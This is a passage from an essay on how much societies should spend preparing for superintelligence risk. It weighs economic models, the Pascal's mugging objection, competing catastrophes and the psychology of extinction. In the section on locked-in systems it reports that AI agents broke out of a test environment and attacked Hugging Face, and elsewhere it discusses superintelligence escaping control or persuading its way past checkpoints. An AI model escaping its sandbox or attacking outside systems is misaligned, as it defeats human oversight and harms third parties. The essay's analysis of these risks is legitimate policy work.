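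Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the main values at random, with the starting risk between 0 and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%.

Zero is best when even the first dollar does too little good. Jones gives an approximate test for this:

ξ × T × W < 1

ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years of spending, and W is what removing that risk is worth, in years of GDP. At the baseline the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If money were only a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount would be nothing. The same happens if the starting risk is 0.1%.

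These results are hard to reconcile with Jones's own valuation of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP and removes a third of a 1% risk. Jones values removing the whole risk at about 1.2 years' GDP, so removing a third is worth about 0.4 years' GDP, a quarter of what it costs. The discrepancy appears to arise because the model uses ten years of spending to calculate the fall in risk but only one year of lost consumption to calculate the cost. With all ten years of cost included, T drops out of the test, the baseline product falls from 3 to 0.3, and the best amount to spend is zero.

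Correcting for this weakens Jones's percentages but doesn't refute his argument. A starting risk of 5%, which he cites as a typical answer from AI researchers, would still justify spending about 8% of GDP a year. The model also assumes that the first billion dollars achieves hardly more than the hundredth billion. In a field as small as AI safety, the first projects are probably much better than later ones, so a modest budget could be worthwhile even where the model's optimal spending is zero.

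### What the money would have to achieve

It is easier to ask how far a budget must reduce the risk to pay for itself. At $10 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3.3 quadrillion, so

cut in risk needed = total spending / $3.3 quadrillion

| Spending each year for ten years | Total | Cut in risk needed, in percentage points | As a share of a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion, about the 2026 level of grants and institutes | $20 billion | 0.0006 | 0.06% |
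| $33 billion, or $1,000 per American over the decade | $330 billion | 0.01 | 1% |
| $100 billion | $1 trillion | 0.03 | 3% |
| $310 billion, about 1% of American GDP | $3.1 trillion | 0.09 | 9% |
| $4.9 trillion, or 15.8% of GDP | $49 trillion | 1.5 | 150%, which is impossible |

Discounting and accounting for everyone being ten years older would together raise the required cuts by about half. Counting lives in other countries would make the required cuts much smaller.

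Jones has no data on how much safety spending reduces the risk. He writes that his value for responsiveness "seems plausible", and notes in his slides that the argument is incomplete until someone can say how effective the spending would be. Nobody can measure this directly, because we can't count how often civilisation survives with and without a safety programme. Still, Jones also says in his slides that $100 billion a year is straightforward to justify, and the evidence seems to support that figure better than 15.8% of GDP. To justify it, a programme fifty times the present size would have to remove one part in 33 of a 1% risk. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said he couldn't give the exact number but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

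A second economic model gives a similarly large figure. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner find that even at a 1% risk, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever. They compare a risky future with one in which the payment makes success certain. Like the $100,000 per person, the 10% is therefore the most that complete safety could be worth, and no available research programme can guarantee it.

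Another criticism, made in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), is that Jones and others assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without asking what incentives it would have to harm or help them. If it had good reasons to trade with people or leave them alone, δ would be lower, and so would the best budget. The cautious response is to use a lower probability, since nobody has observed how a superintelligence would weigh such reasons.

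### The same rule for an asteroid

The *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* cites estimates that put the yearly chance of extinction from an asteroid or comet at 1 in 100 million or less. Over a decade that is at most 1 in 10 million. With the same responsiveness and the same value of life, Jones's rule gives

0.01 × 0.00001% × 180 = 0.000018%

or one cent per American for the whole decade, about $3 million in total. The result is 100,000 times smaller than the one for AI, and the entire difference comes from the probability.

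Assuming equal responsiveness understates how much spending can reduce the risk from asteroids, because astronomers already know how to search for them. But even a responsiveness of 1, a hundred times higher, would justify only about $33 million a year, while NASA spends about $300 million. Its budget makes sense mainly because of smaller asteroids, which hit far more often.

The rule also gives the extinction risk at which present spending on AI, $1.94 billion a year, would be about right. That risk is about 0.06% over the decade if responsiveness is 0.01 and only American lives count. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 comes to about 0.05% per decade if spread evenly, so by their forecast the world now spends roughly enough. By the AI experts' forecast of 3%, it should spend six or seven times as much. The right amount is higher under both forecasts if the lives of non-Americans also count,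 or if the first projects are more effective than Jones's cautious figure implies.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Many philosophers who worry about extinction point to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the interests of people alive today are enough to justify much more spending on prevention, even without counting future people.

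They begin with Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics, and add his 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about a 17% chance of a catastrophe, or about 1.85% per decade. They define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

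Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over the decade, and they judge that it would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, the package would save about

0.1% × 5/9 × 330 million ≈ 180,000

The expected number of American lives saved is worth $1.27 trillion if each life is valued at $7 million, the bottom of the range the US Department of Transportation used in 2021. Discounting this for ten years at 7% a year, the highest rate American agencies were using, leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, would go to people who are already alive. With the values considered most reasonable in the paper, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

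Their argument has the advantage of using rules that governments already apply to roads and factories. Its weak point is the 0.1-point figure, which is a judgement. They ask readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. On their cautious assumptions, the package would still break even at about 0.06 points, which leaves some room for error but not much.

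The items listed in the package come to about $320 billion, nearly all of it for vaccines, protective equipment and a system for finding new pathogens in wastewater. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion over ten years, or $1 billion a year, which donors may already have exceeded in 2026. The case for the pandemic measures is also stronger, because their value can be estimated from past pandemics, while superintelligence has no past disaster to base an estimate on. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year.

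On the same assumptions, though, the AI portion needs to achieve very little. If $400 billion breaks even at 0.06 percentage points, the $10 billion for AI breaks even at about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 chance in 65,000. Anyone who thinks AI safety research has a real prospect of working should find that easy to accept.

Shulman and Thornley also doubt that counting future generations would improve policy much, because each new safety measure leaves less risk for the next one to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10% chance that an escape leads to an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, but then halving the other removes only a quarter of a point. Refuges are an exception because they could allow humanity to recover but would save few people now alive, so ordinary cost-benefit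 analysis gives little reason to build them. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year for the sake of future generations, refuges could receive $1.65 billion a year.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Averages can mislead when the worst outcomes are very bad and their probabilities are unknown. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman made this argument about climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He argued that we can learn a good deal from past observations about common outcomes, but very little about extreme ones. Forecasters therefore have to allow for having misjudged how widely outcomes can vary, which makes extreme outcomes more probable than they would otherwise seem. Statisticians call the resulting distribution fat-tailed.

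In a fat-tailed distribution, the probability of a disaster falls fairly slowly as its scale s increases, for example in proportion to 1/s⁴. Weitzman's measure of harm is the value of a little extra consumption to people who have lost almost everything, and it grows exponentially, like eˢ. The contribution of each scale of disaster to the average is then

eˢ / s⁴

which is about 2 when s is 10, about 3,000 when s is 20 and about 13 million when s is 30. The rarer disasters contribute more, so the average has no limit. More evidence makes the probability fall faster, perhaps as 1/s¹⁰, but the exponential always overtakes it in the end. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem because it means that cost-benefit analysis can fail to give a stable answer.

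To get a finite answer, he had to assume a limit on how bad things can get. He set it using λ, the value of avoiding the end of civilisation, per person and as a multiple of yearly consumption. In one version of his model, a person's wellbeing is λ + 1 − 1/c, where c is 1 today, and it is zero if civilisation ends. Suppose the chance of that is 0.5%. If λ is 1,000, average wellbeing is 0.995 × 1,000 = 995, and the share w of consumption worth giving up to remove the danger satisfies

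1,001 − 1/(1 − w) = 995

so w is 83%. If λ is only 100, Weitzman's rough value for an ordinary life, w falls to 33%. The answer therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody knows how to measure.

His fellow economist William Nordhaus (2010) replied that the problem is less general than it looks, because losses become indefinitely large only under limited conditions on uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. Weitzman (2011), who had already answered an earlier round of Nordhaus's criticism, said that he cared far more about the basic ideas than the technicalities. The basic idea holds even if the losses are finite. When experience puts no limit on how bad an outcome could be, planners who ignore the worst cases may leave out the most important part of the calculation.

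Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among other possible catastrophes, although he considered climate change much more worrying than the rest. He worried less about asteroids because astronomers know their orbits and how often they have hit Earth. By that standard, superintelligence is a clear candidate for the theorem because there is no record of its effects. But the theorem doesn't determine how much to spend on preparation, and it applies to remedies too. Weitzman asked how to compare the extreme risks of a warming climate with those of geoengineering. Similarly, an authority strong enough to stop anyone from ever building a superintelligence might become a tyranny that nobody could remove, and the probability of that is just as uncertain.

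### Pascal's mugging

If a large enough disaster justifies any expense, anyone who can describe one can demand money. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with a fantastic reward. He can make up for your doubt by promising more. If you think there is only one chance in a trillion that he is telling the truth, he can promise the equivalent of $1,000 trillion. His offer is then worth $1,000 on average, and you seem obliged to hand over the $10 in your wallet.

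Critics say the argument for preparing for superintelligence works in the same way, with trillions of future people as the reward. The criticism is fair when the argument depends on such numbers. Shulman and Thornley make the related objection that counting all possible future people would lead governments to impose extreme sacrifices on the living for tiny reductions in risk, and they think voters would rightly refuse.

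The Pascal's mugging objection is much weaker against a calculation that counts only people alive today, because the stakes then have a limit. Reducing the risk to Americans by one in a trillion is worth $3.3 quadrillion divided by a trillion, or $3,300 for the entire country, and inventing a larger disaster can't raise that figure. The probabilities in dispute are also not especially small. An American's chance of dying on the roads over a decade is about 0.12%, and people buy cars with airbags because of it.

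The problem does return when funders assess a single project. A $10 million grant pays for itself if it reduces the risk of extinction by about 3 in a billion, and nobody can tell a project that does this from one that does nothing. The grant might also do harm if the research helped companies build dangerous systems sooner. Funders can partly avoid these difficulties by judging a whole programme, where the required effect is large enough to debate, and by asking whether each project solves a specific problem, such as detecting an agent that has left its test environment.

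### Thorstad on the far future

David Thorstad, who also doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen, challenges the idea that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that people who think the risk is high should value reducing it less than they do. It sounds backwards, but a simple model shows the logic. Suppose that humanity faces the same risk r in every century. The number of centuries it can expect to survive is

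(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, that is 4 centuries. Removing all the risk from the present century raises it to 5, a gain of one. If r is 1%, doing the same raises it from 99 to 100, again a gain of one. Making this century safe adds only one century on average because the later ones remain as dangerous as before.

The gain becomes enormous only if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. Humanity can then expect 8,000 centuries, and removing this century's risk adds another 2,000. The assumption that the danger is temporary is called the time of perils hypothesis, and *High risk, low reward* concludes that the evidence for it is weak. People who believe in superintelligence often expect it to end the dangerous period by preventing wars and pandemics for good. It might, but they are then relying on a second speculative claim.

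*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that nobody should be very confident that humanity will or won't last for an extremely long time. Uncertainty about the long-run risk raises the expected length of the future. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 0.005%, but if it is 0.01%, the chance is 37%. Someone who thinks these two figures equally likely should put the chance of survival at about 18%, nearly all of it from the safer case. In the same way, even a 1% credence in the time of perils hypothesis above would add about 20 centuries' worth of value to making this century safe.

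That reply restores a large value, but that value depends on how plausible one finds a hypothesis about the next million years. Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that common errors in these calculations exaggerate the value of reducing risk, perhaps by enough to threaten the moral case for it. Governments do not need to settle this dispute, because he criticises arguments about the far future, and the calculations by Jones and by Shulman and Thornley give future generations no weight. Removing a 1% risk to people now alive is worth $100,000 to each American whether humanity then lasts one more century or 10,000 centuries.

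### Could anyone spend the money well?

A budget can pass every test so far and still achieve nothing if there is nothing useful to buy. One per cent of American GDP would pay for 310,000 researchers at $1 million each, whereas specialist organisations employed about 1,100 people in 2025. Hiring at that scale would make the shortage of people able to lead new teams far worse, and many of the recruits would probably do ordinary AI research under a different name.

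Preparation can cost lost output as well as research salaries. The 4% of GDP in the Covid-19 benchmark was mostly lost output, as people stopped doing things that were profitable but dangerous. The closest equivalent in AI would be to release models later, or never build some of them, and accept slower growth. If AI were going to raise economic growth by one percentage point, delaying it by a year would leave GDP about 1% lower in every later year. A delay can therefore cost as much as the largest research budget, even with no new researchers, but it makes people safer only if somebody uses the extra time.

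Funders could also expand the field in steps to find out how much money it can use well. If spending doubled every year from $2 billion, it would take nearly six years to reach $100 billion. Along the way, funders could check whether companies were catching escaped agents sooner, or whether new teams were finding faults that the old ones had missed, and stop increasing the budget if neither was happening. But someone who expects superintelligence in the early 2030s may not have six years. For them, waiting for evidence that the money works is also risky, so it is reasonable to accept more waste in return for an earlier start.

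## Should other dangers come first?

Money and staff devoted to superintelligence can't also go to pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. Some critics accept that a superintelligence could be dangerous but still give it low priority. One group thinks people could cause the same disasters sooner with weaker tools, and another thinks talk of extinction takes attention from harm happening now.

### Weapons before minds

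Sotos (2021), a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, makes the first case in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*. The paper distinguishes a central system, which makes decisions, from the peripheral systems it acts through, such as weapons, laboratories and power grids. A superintelligence without peripheral systems would harm nobody, because it would be like a "locked-in" patient, who is conscious but cannot move or speak. Stalin was not superintelligent, but he used the Soviet security apparatus to kill a million people in 1937 and 1938, and Sotos writes that the same brain could not have done this in Switzerland.

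People can already use the most dangerous peripheral systems, so a superintelligence would only be one more user. Those people also have what Sotos calls savants, software that far exceeds humans in one or a few fields. Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that designs a plague and tricks people into making it. Sotos expects malicious people with savant software to make such a plague first, because software that is good only at biology should be easier to build than a superintelligence, which must by definition be good at biology and everything else.

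He then estimates how much risk a superintelligence would add. If N people each have a chance P of ending civilisation in any year, civilisation has even odds of lasting

ln 0.5 / (N × ln(1 − P)) ≈ 0.69 / (N × P) years

If each of 3,000 molecular biologists has a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, the median time until one of them does is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same annual chance shortens that by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is 23 years, and adding a superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours.

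These tiny losses come from assuming that a superintelligence is no more dangerous than one biologist. Sotos also tries a 5% chance per year, equal to the risk from 50,000 biologists. In his first example, that would cut the 231 years to about 13. He argues that a world with 50,000 such people is nearer and more probable than software that wants to kill us all, and he counts about 180,000 people who published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million yearly chance of creating a civilisation-ending plague, the median survival time would be 3.8 years. But at that rate, civilisation would have had only about a 14% chance of surviving from 2015 to 2026. It did survive, so either far fewer people have the ability or they are much less likely to use it.

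Sotos also argues that other dangers limit how much risk a superintelligence could add. If biologists alone made collapse 99% likely within 20 years, a superintelligence could add at most one percentage point. This is true, but the limit matters only when the other dangers are close to certain. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 from everything except AI at about 0.6%, far too low for the limit to matter. Making biotechnology safer, as Sotos proposes, would also raise the limit.

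His argument about biotechnology itself is stronger, and the danger it describes doesn't require a superintelligence. He counts two people who could start a nuclear catastrophe on their own, whereas the number who could make a dangerous microbe grows as equipment gets cheaper and software replaces scarce expertise. Defenders have the harder job because microbes can spread widely before anyone has a vaccine, treatments, unlike weapons, have to be safe, and defenders must prepare for every pathogen an attacker might choose.

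Sotos counts the collapse of civilisation as an existential threat even if people survive it, and his ranking is more plausible for collapse than for extinction. The superforecasters thought pandemics were nearly as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about 30 times as likely as pandemics to cause extinction.

### Are today's systems locked in?

No leading AI company runs its models in the isolation that Sotos begins with. He counts words as a peripheral system because a pamphlet can help start a revolution, so even a chatbot that only answers questions acts on the world through its readers. Agents can also run programs and use other computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out during a test and attacked Hugging Face. Engineers therefore have to keep a system isolated even when it tries to get out. Their employers have a commercial reason to limit that isolation,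 because an agent that can't reach a customer's files is of little use to the customer.

The attack supports another part of Sotos's case. He warned in 2021 that the systems that supply food, water and energy were connected to the internet without safeguards like those around nuclear weapons, in a country that couldn't stop 48 billion robocalls a year. The agents that reached Hugging Face were far from superintelligent, and better defences would have helped against human criminals too. Sotos adds that even a superintelligence might need things that take time to make, such as billions of doses of a virus, which could give people time to stop it.

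His advice to protect laboratories and infrastructure is good whether or not superintelligence is coming, but his conclusion that concern about superintelligence is "possibly superfluous" is much weaker. He accepts that a superintelligence might invent new weapons but thinks it wouldn't need them while it could use existing ones. If people follow his advice and put existing weapons out of its reach, it would need new ones.

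### Important, but urgent?

The second group of critics responded to the extinction statement of May 2023, which called for AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied the same day that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They argued that the world was still in a pandemic, Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and catastrophic climate change had very likely begun. They thought most signatories believed runaway AI would require a scientific advance that nobody could predict. They also argued that a "rogue human" could use AI to do whatever a rogue AI might do, long before such an advance.

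Lazar and colleagues also distrusted the company leaders who had signed. They argued that these leaders were well placed to gain power and wealth from AI, and that the rules they proposed would strengthen their position. If the leaders really believed that existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres. Lazar and colleagues asked why anyone should trust a society to manage future AI if it won't manage the AI it has, and wanted institutions that would reduce present harms and be ready for new ones.

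Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, add that attention is limited. Governments pass only so many laws a year, and researchers can't study everything. Some measures also conflict. A ban on publishing AI models openly might stop a dangerous one from spreading, but it could make AI companies less transparent and protect monopolies. The four researchers, one of whom is a vice president at Google, support some work on extinction but oppose making it a global priority. AI depends on people for its electricity and chips, and they expect a long series of checkpoints, such as the full automation of mining and manufacturing, at which people could see the danger and step in. They compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which society spends little on preventing because one is unlikely.

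The asteroid comparison gives the critics little support, because astronomers have already found nearly all the largest near-Earth asteroids. Urgency depends on how long preparation takes as well as on when the danger arrives. If it takes 20 years to learn how to control a superintelligence, one that is 25 years away is already an urgent problem. The critics' belief that superintelligence would require an unforeseeable breakthrough was easier to hold in 2023, before three more years of rapid progress. Their point about conflicting rules is stronger, because a legislature considering open models has to decide which danger worries it more.

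Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a book that a superintelligence would kill everyone, reply on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, that the world is "big and troubled enough" for nuclear war, bioterrorism and superintelligence all to be real threats. They ask readers to imagine that nuclear power plants became more profitable as their uranium became more enriched, but that at some unknown level of enrichment a plant would explode and ignite the atmosphere. In this scenario, half a dozen companies are enriching uranium as fast as they can, and each says it would rather take part than watch.

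The uranium story is a fair answer to anyone who wants to wait for a checkpoint, since the last safe level would look much like the ones before it. But the story assumes that a deadly threshold exists, and sceptical works such as *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) question the reasoning behind that assumption. It also doesn't help a finance minister who agrees that all three threats are real and has to divide a budget between them.

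### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The editors of *Nature* told readers in 2023 to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers. Whether such talk distracts anyone is partly a factual question. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the claim that it does into four supposed effects: talk of extinction increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the debate, helps companies steer the debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems instead of present ones. For each effect, they ask whether it has happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would take attention from present harms.

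Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claim that concern about AI catastrophe distracts from current problems is largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. Executives are influential in most industries, and in tobacco and energy they used their influence to play down risks. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. For instance, removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction. Risto Uuk, one of the seven who wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, but readers can check the examples for themselves.

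They also consider a claim close to Sotos's, that AI is dangerous only because people are careless or malicious, so it is enough to make people behave better. If "careless" covers every decision that could lead to disaster, the claim is true but gives no guidance. If it means something more specific, somebody has to study the disasters to find out which kinds of carelessness matter. They doubt checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists, such as cutting off its resources, because it could be good enough at planning and persuasion to get round them.

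Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make the public less worried about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (University of Zurich, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*). They registered their plans beforehand so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis later. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern.

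This is good evidence against the idea that a person has a fixed amount of worry and that extinction uses it up. But survey respondents can worry about two things without giving anything up, while a ministry that hires an expert on rogue AI may have to do without an expert on discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. The experiments also measured reactions to a set of headlines, which may differ from the effect of years of coverage. The title of *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a favourable blog post about the result, overstates it, because the experiments found only that one worry doesn't displace the other, not that it strengthens it.

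Warnings about extinction may also have had too little effect on the public to draw much attention away from other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy groups, argued that these warnings had not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that people became more concerned when they heard about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. They wrote before AI became an election issue in 2026.

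If concern about AI distracts from other dangers, it most likely does so among funders who already care about extinction. One such funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave far more to AI than to biology in 2025. This doesn't prove that AI took money from biology, since some donors might have given less without AI as a cause. But each dollar can go to only one cause, and Sotos would say that most of this money went to the wrong one. Governments can raise both budgets at once, as Britain did in October 2026.

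### When two good measures are one too many

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that it can be a mistake for a government to pay for several large measures, even if each would be worth more than it costs on its own. Paying for one leaves people poorer, so paying for the next hurts them more.

Their simplest case has two catastrophes, each certain to halve consumption at some future date. Preventing either costs 35% of consumption, both today and at that date. Wellbeing in each period is −1/c, where c is consumption, so it falls faster the poorer people get.

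| | Consumption today | Consumption later | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Preventing either catastrophe alone is worth up to 40% of consumption and costs 35%. Preventing both is better than preventing neither, but preventing only one is best. This is because once people have paid to prevent the first, preventing the second is worth only 33% of their remaining consumption and still costs 35%.

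In the full model, catastrophes strike at random and can happen more than once. Each measure has a worth w, the largest share of consumption people would give up forever to have it, and a cost τ, the share they would actually have to give up. Martin and Pindyck convert both into changes in wellbeing:

B = (1 − w)^(1−γ) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1−γ) − 1

Here γ is aversion to risk, as in Charles Jones's model of growth and extinction, and is above 1. The government should choose the set of measures with the highest score:

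(1 + all the Bs added together) / (all the (1 + K)s multiplied together)

Doing nothing scores 1. Suppose γ is 3, the first measure is worth 60% and costs 20%, and the second is worth 20% and costs 10%. B is then 5.25 for the first measure and 0.56 for the second, while K is 0.56 and 0.23. The first measure alone scores 6.25/1.56 = 4.0, the second alone 1.27 and the two together 3.5. The government should therefore pay for the first and leave the second, even though the second is worth twice its cost. As a shortcut, once the first measure is certain to go ahead, the second is worth adding only if

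B₂/K₂ > 1 + B₁

and here 2.4 falls well short of 6.25.

The government also can't always start with the best measure and work down the list. In an example with three catastrophes, the best single measure scores 1.33 and all three measures together score 1.37, but the other two without it score 1.41. To be sure of finding the best set, the government has to compare all the combinations.

Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven dangers, not including AI, using numbers they describe as speculative. If γ is 2, society should prevent five of them, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. If γ is 4, it should prevent four, including a climate catastrophe, but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. The climate catastrophe is added because it is rare but very severe, and a higher γ means that people dislike risk more and so give more weight to the most severe losses.

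For superintelligence, the result matters mainly if the measures are enormous. The $1.94 billion spent by grant-makers and institutes in 2026 is about 0.006% of American GDP, far too little to make anyone noticeably poorer. A programme that removes a small share of a danger receives only that share of B, so it hardly raises the bar for the next programme. In the worked case, removing 3% of the first danger would raise the bar from 1 to about 1.16, and a measure with benefits many times its cost would easily clear it. At present levels of spending, a government doesn't have to give up pandemic preparation to pay for AI safety research. It would face a conflict if it wanted to replace its entire energy system and also either spent the 15.8% of GDP in Jones's 2025 model or gave up decades of growth by not building advanced AI.

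### Counting deaths

The model measures harm in lost consumption, but people mind dying much more than being poorer. If a life is worth six times what a person consumes in a lifetime, Martin and Pindyck find that avoiding a given chance of death is worth as much as avoiding a fall in consumption at least five times as large. A disease that killed 2% of people would therefore count as at least a 10% fall in consumption. This gives deadly dangers higher priority and makes measures against floods or earthquakes harder to justify if the government has already decided to prevent something that kills more people.

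Extinction fits the model less easily, because someone has to be left to bear the next loss. In the two-catastrophe case, the second catastrophe raises the value of preventing the first from 33% to 40% of consumption, since people who are already poorer suffer more from each further loss. In Sotos's arithmetic, a second danger lowers the value of preventing the first, because the more likely a plague is to end civilisation, the less time people gain by preventing a superintelligence from doing so. Which effect applies depends on whether anyone survives, so Martin and Pindyck's rule suits the lesser harms of AI, such as a long economic collapse, better than extinction.

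### Measures that serve several dangers

A government can avoid much of the conflict by choosing measures that work against more than one danger. When the same policy would prevent two dangers, Martin and Pindyck treat them as a single danger and add their frequencies. In their two-catastrophe case, one measure that prevented both at a cost of 35% of consumption would leave consumption at 0.65 today and later. Total wellbeing would be −3.08, far better than in any row of the table.

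Few real measures are that good, but several help with more than one danger.

| Measure | Where it helps | What it could do about a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Disease monitoring, checks on DNA orders, faster vaccines | Natural, accidental and engineered pandemics | Make one way of killing people harder |
| Secure power, water and hospital networks | Criminals, hostile states, escaped AI agents | Slow it down, perhaps not for long |
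| Food reserves | Eruptions, large asteroid impacts, nuclear war | Feed survivors if people regain control |
| Fewer nuclear weapons | Deliberate and accidental nuclear war | Leave it fewer weapons to misuse |
| Asteroid telescopes | Asteroids | Nothing |
| Research on controlling very capable AI | Superintelligence, and perhaps weaker AI | Prevent the loss of control itself |

Work on AI's present harms may also be a shared measure. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that these harms can worsen other existential risks.

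People who disagree about superintelligence can agree on the first four measures. But a government that funded only these would have done nothing to keep a superintelligence under control, and would be relying on having found every way a superintelligence could do harm.

Whether a measure against several dangers is better than a measure against one depends on which kind of disaster a government most wants to avoid. In a hypothetical example, a biosecurity programme cuts the danger from pandemics by a tenth and the danger from AI by a twentieth, while an AI safety programme at the same price cuts the danger from AI by a tenth. On the superforecasters' risk estimates, biosecurity would reduce the chance of losing a tenth of humanity by 2100 by 0.29 percentage points, and AI safety by 0.21. But AI safety would reduce the chance of extinction more, by 0.04 points compared with 0.02 for biosecurity.

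## Why might societies prepare too little?

A government can know that a measure is worth its cost and still not pay for it. Psychologists look for the reason in how people judge risk, and political scientists in what politicians gain by acting. Better information might correct a misjudgement, but it won't help much if everyone understands the danger and is still better off leaving it to somebody else.

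### Judging by what people remember

People tend to judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. This works tolerably well for car crashes and badly for anything rare or new. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) gives an example from California. In January 2005 experts were already calling the weak levees in the Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale repairs didn't begin until after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. The next year, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion of flood-control bonds. Support reached 67% in Los Angeles County, even though most of the work would not protect that county.

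Concern about flooding faded soon after Hurricane Katrina, even in New Orleans. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. The surveys asked different questions, which exaggerates the fall, but the fall is too large for the wording alone to explain.

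However, living through a disaster doesn't reliably make people want to prepare. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study of American voters that traced opposition to a lack of information about the advantages of preparation over relief, not to a lack of experience. This is better evidence than one Californian vote. It also suggests that governments needn't wait for Senator Warner's "holy heck moment" if they can explain the benefits of preparation. That is harder with superintelligence, because nobody can point to damage that earlier preparation prevented.

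### Is extinction much worse than near-extinction?

People also respond weakly to the size of a loss. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the bigger difference between peace and the first war, but he thought it lay between the two wars, because only extinction ends humanity's future.

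*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested his guess by asking participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills 100%. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. They then said whether the step from 0% to 80% or the step from 80% to 100% was worse. The table gives the share who chose the step from 80% to 100%, and so regarded extinction as uniquely bad.

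| What participants read | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plain version | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims of extinction and overlook the future it would prevent. More participants found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were less prominent, because the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them or because it killed zebras instead of humans (though the American result for sterilisation could be due to chance). Reminding participants of the long-term future roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Among 28 people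 who already considered existential risk the most important cause, 86% found it uniquely bad without a reminder.

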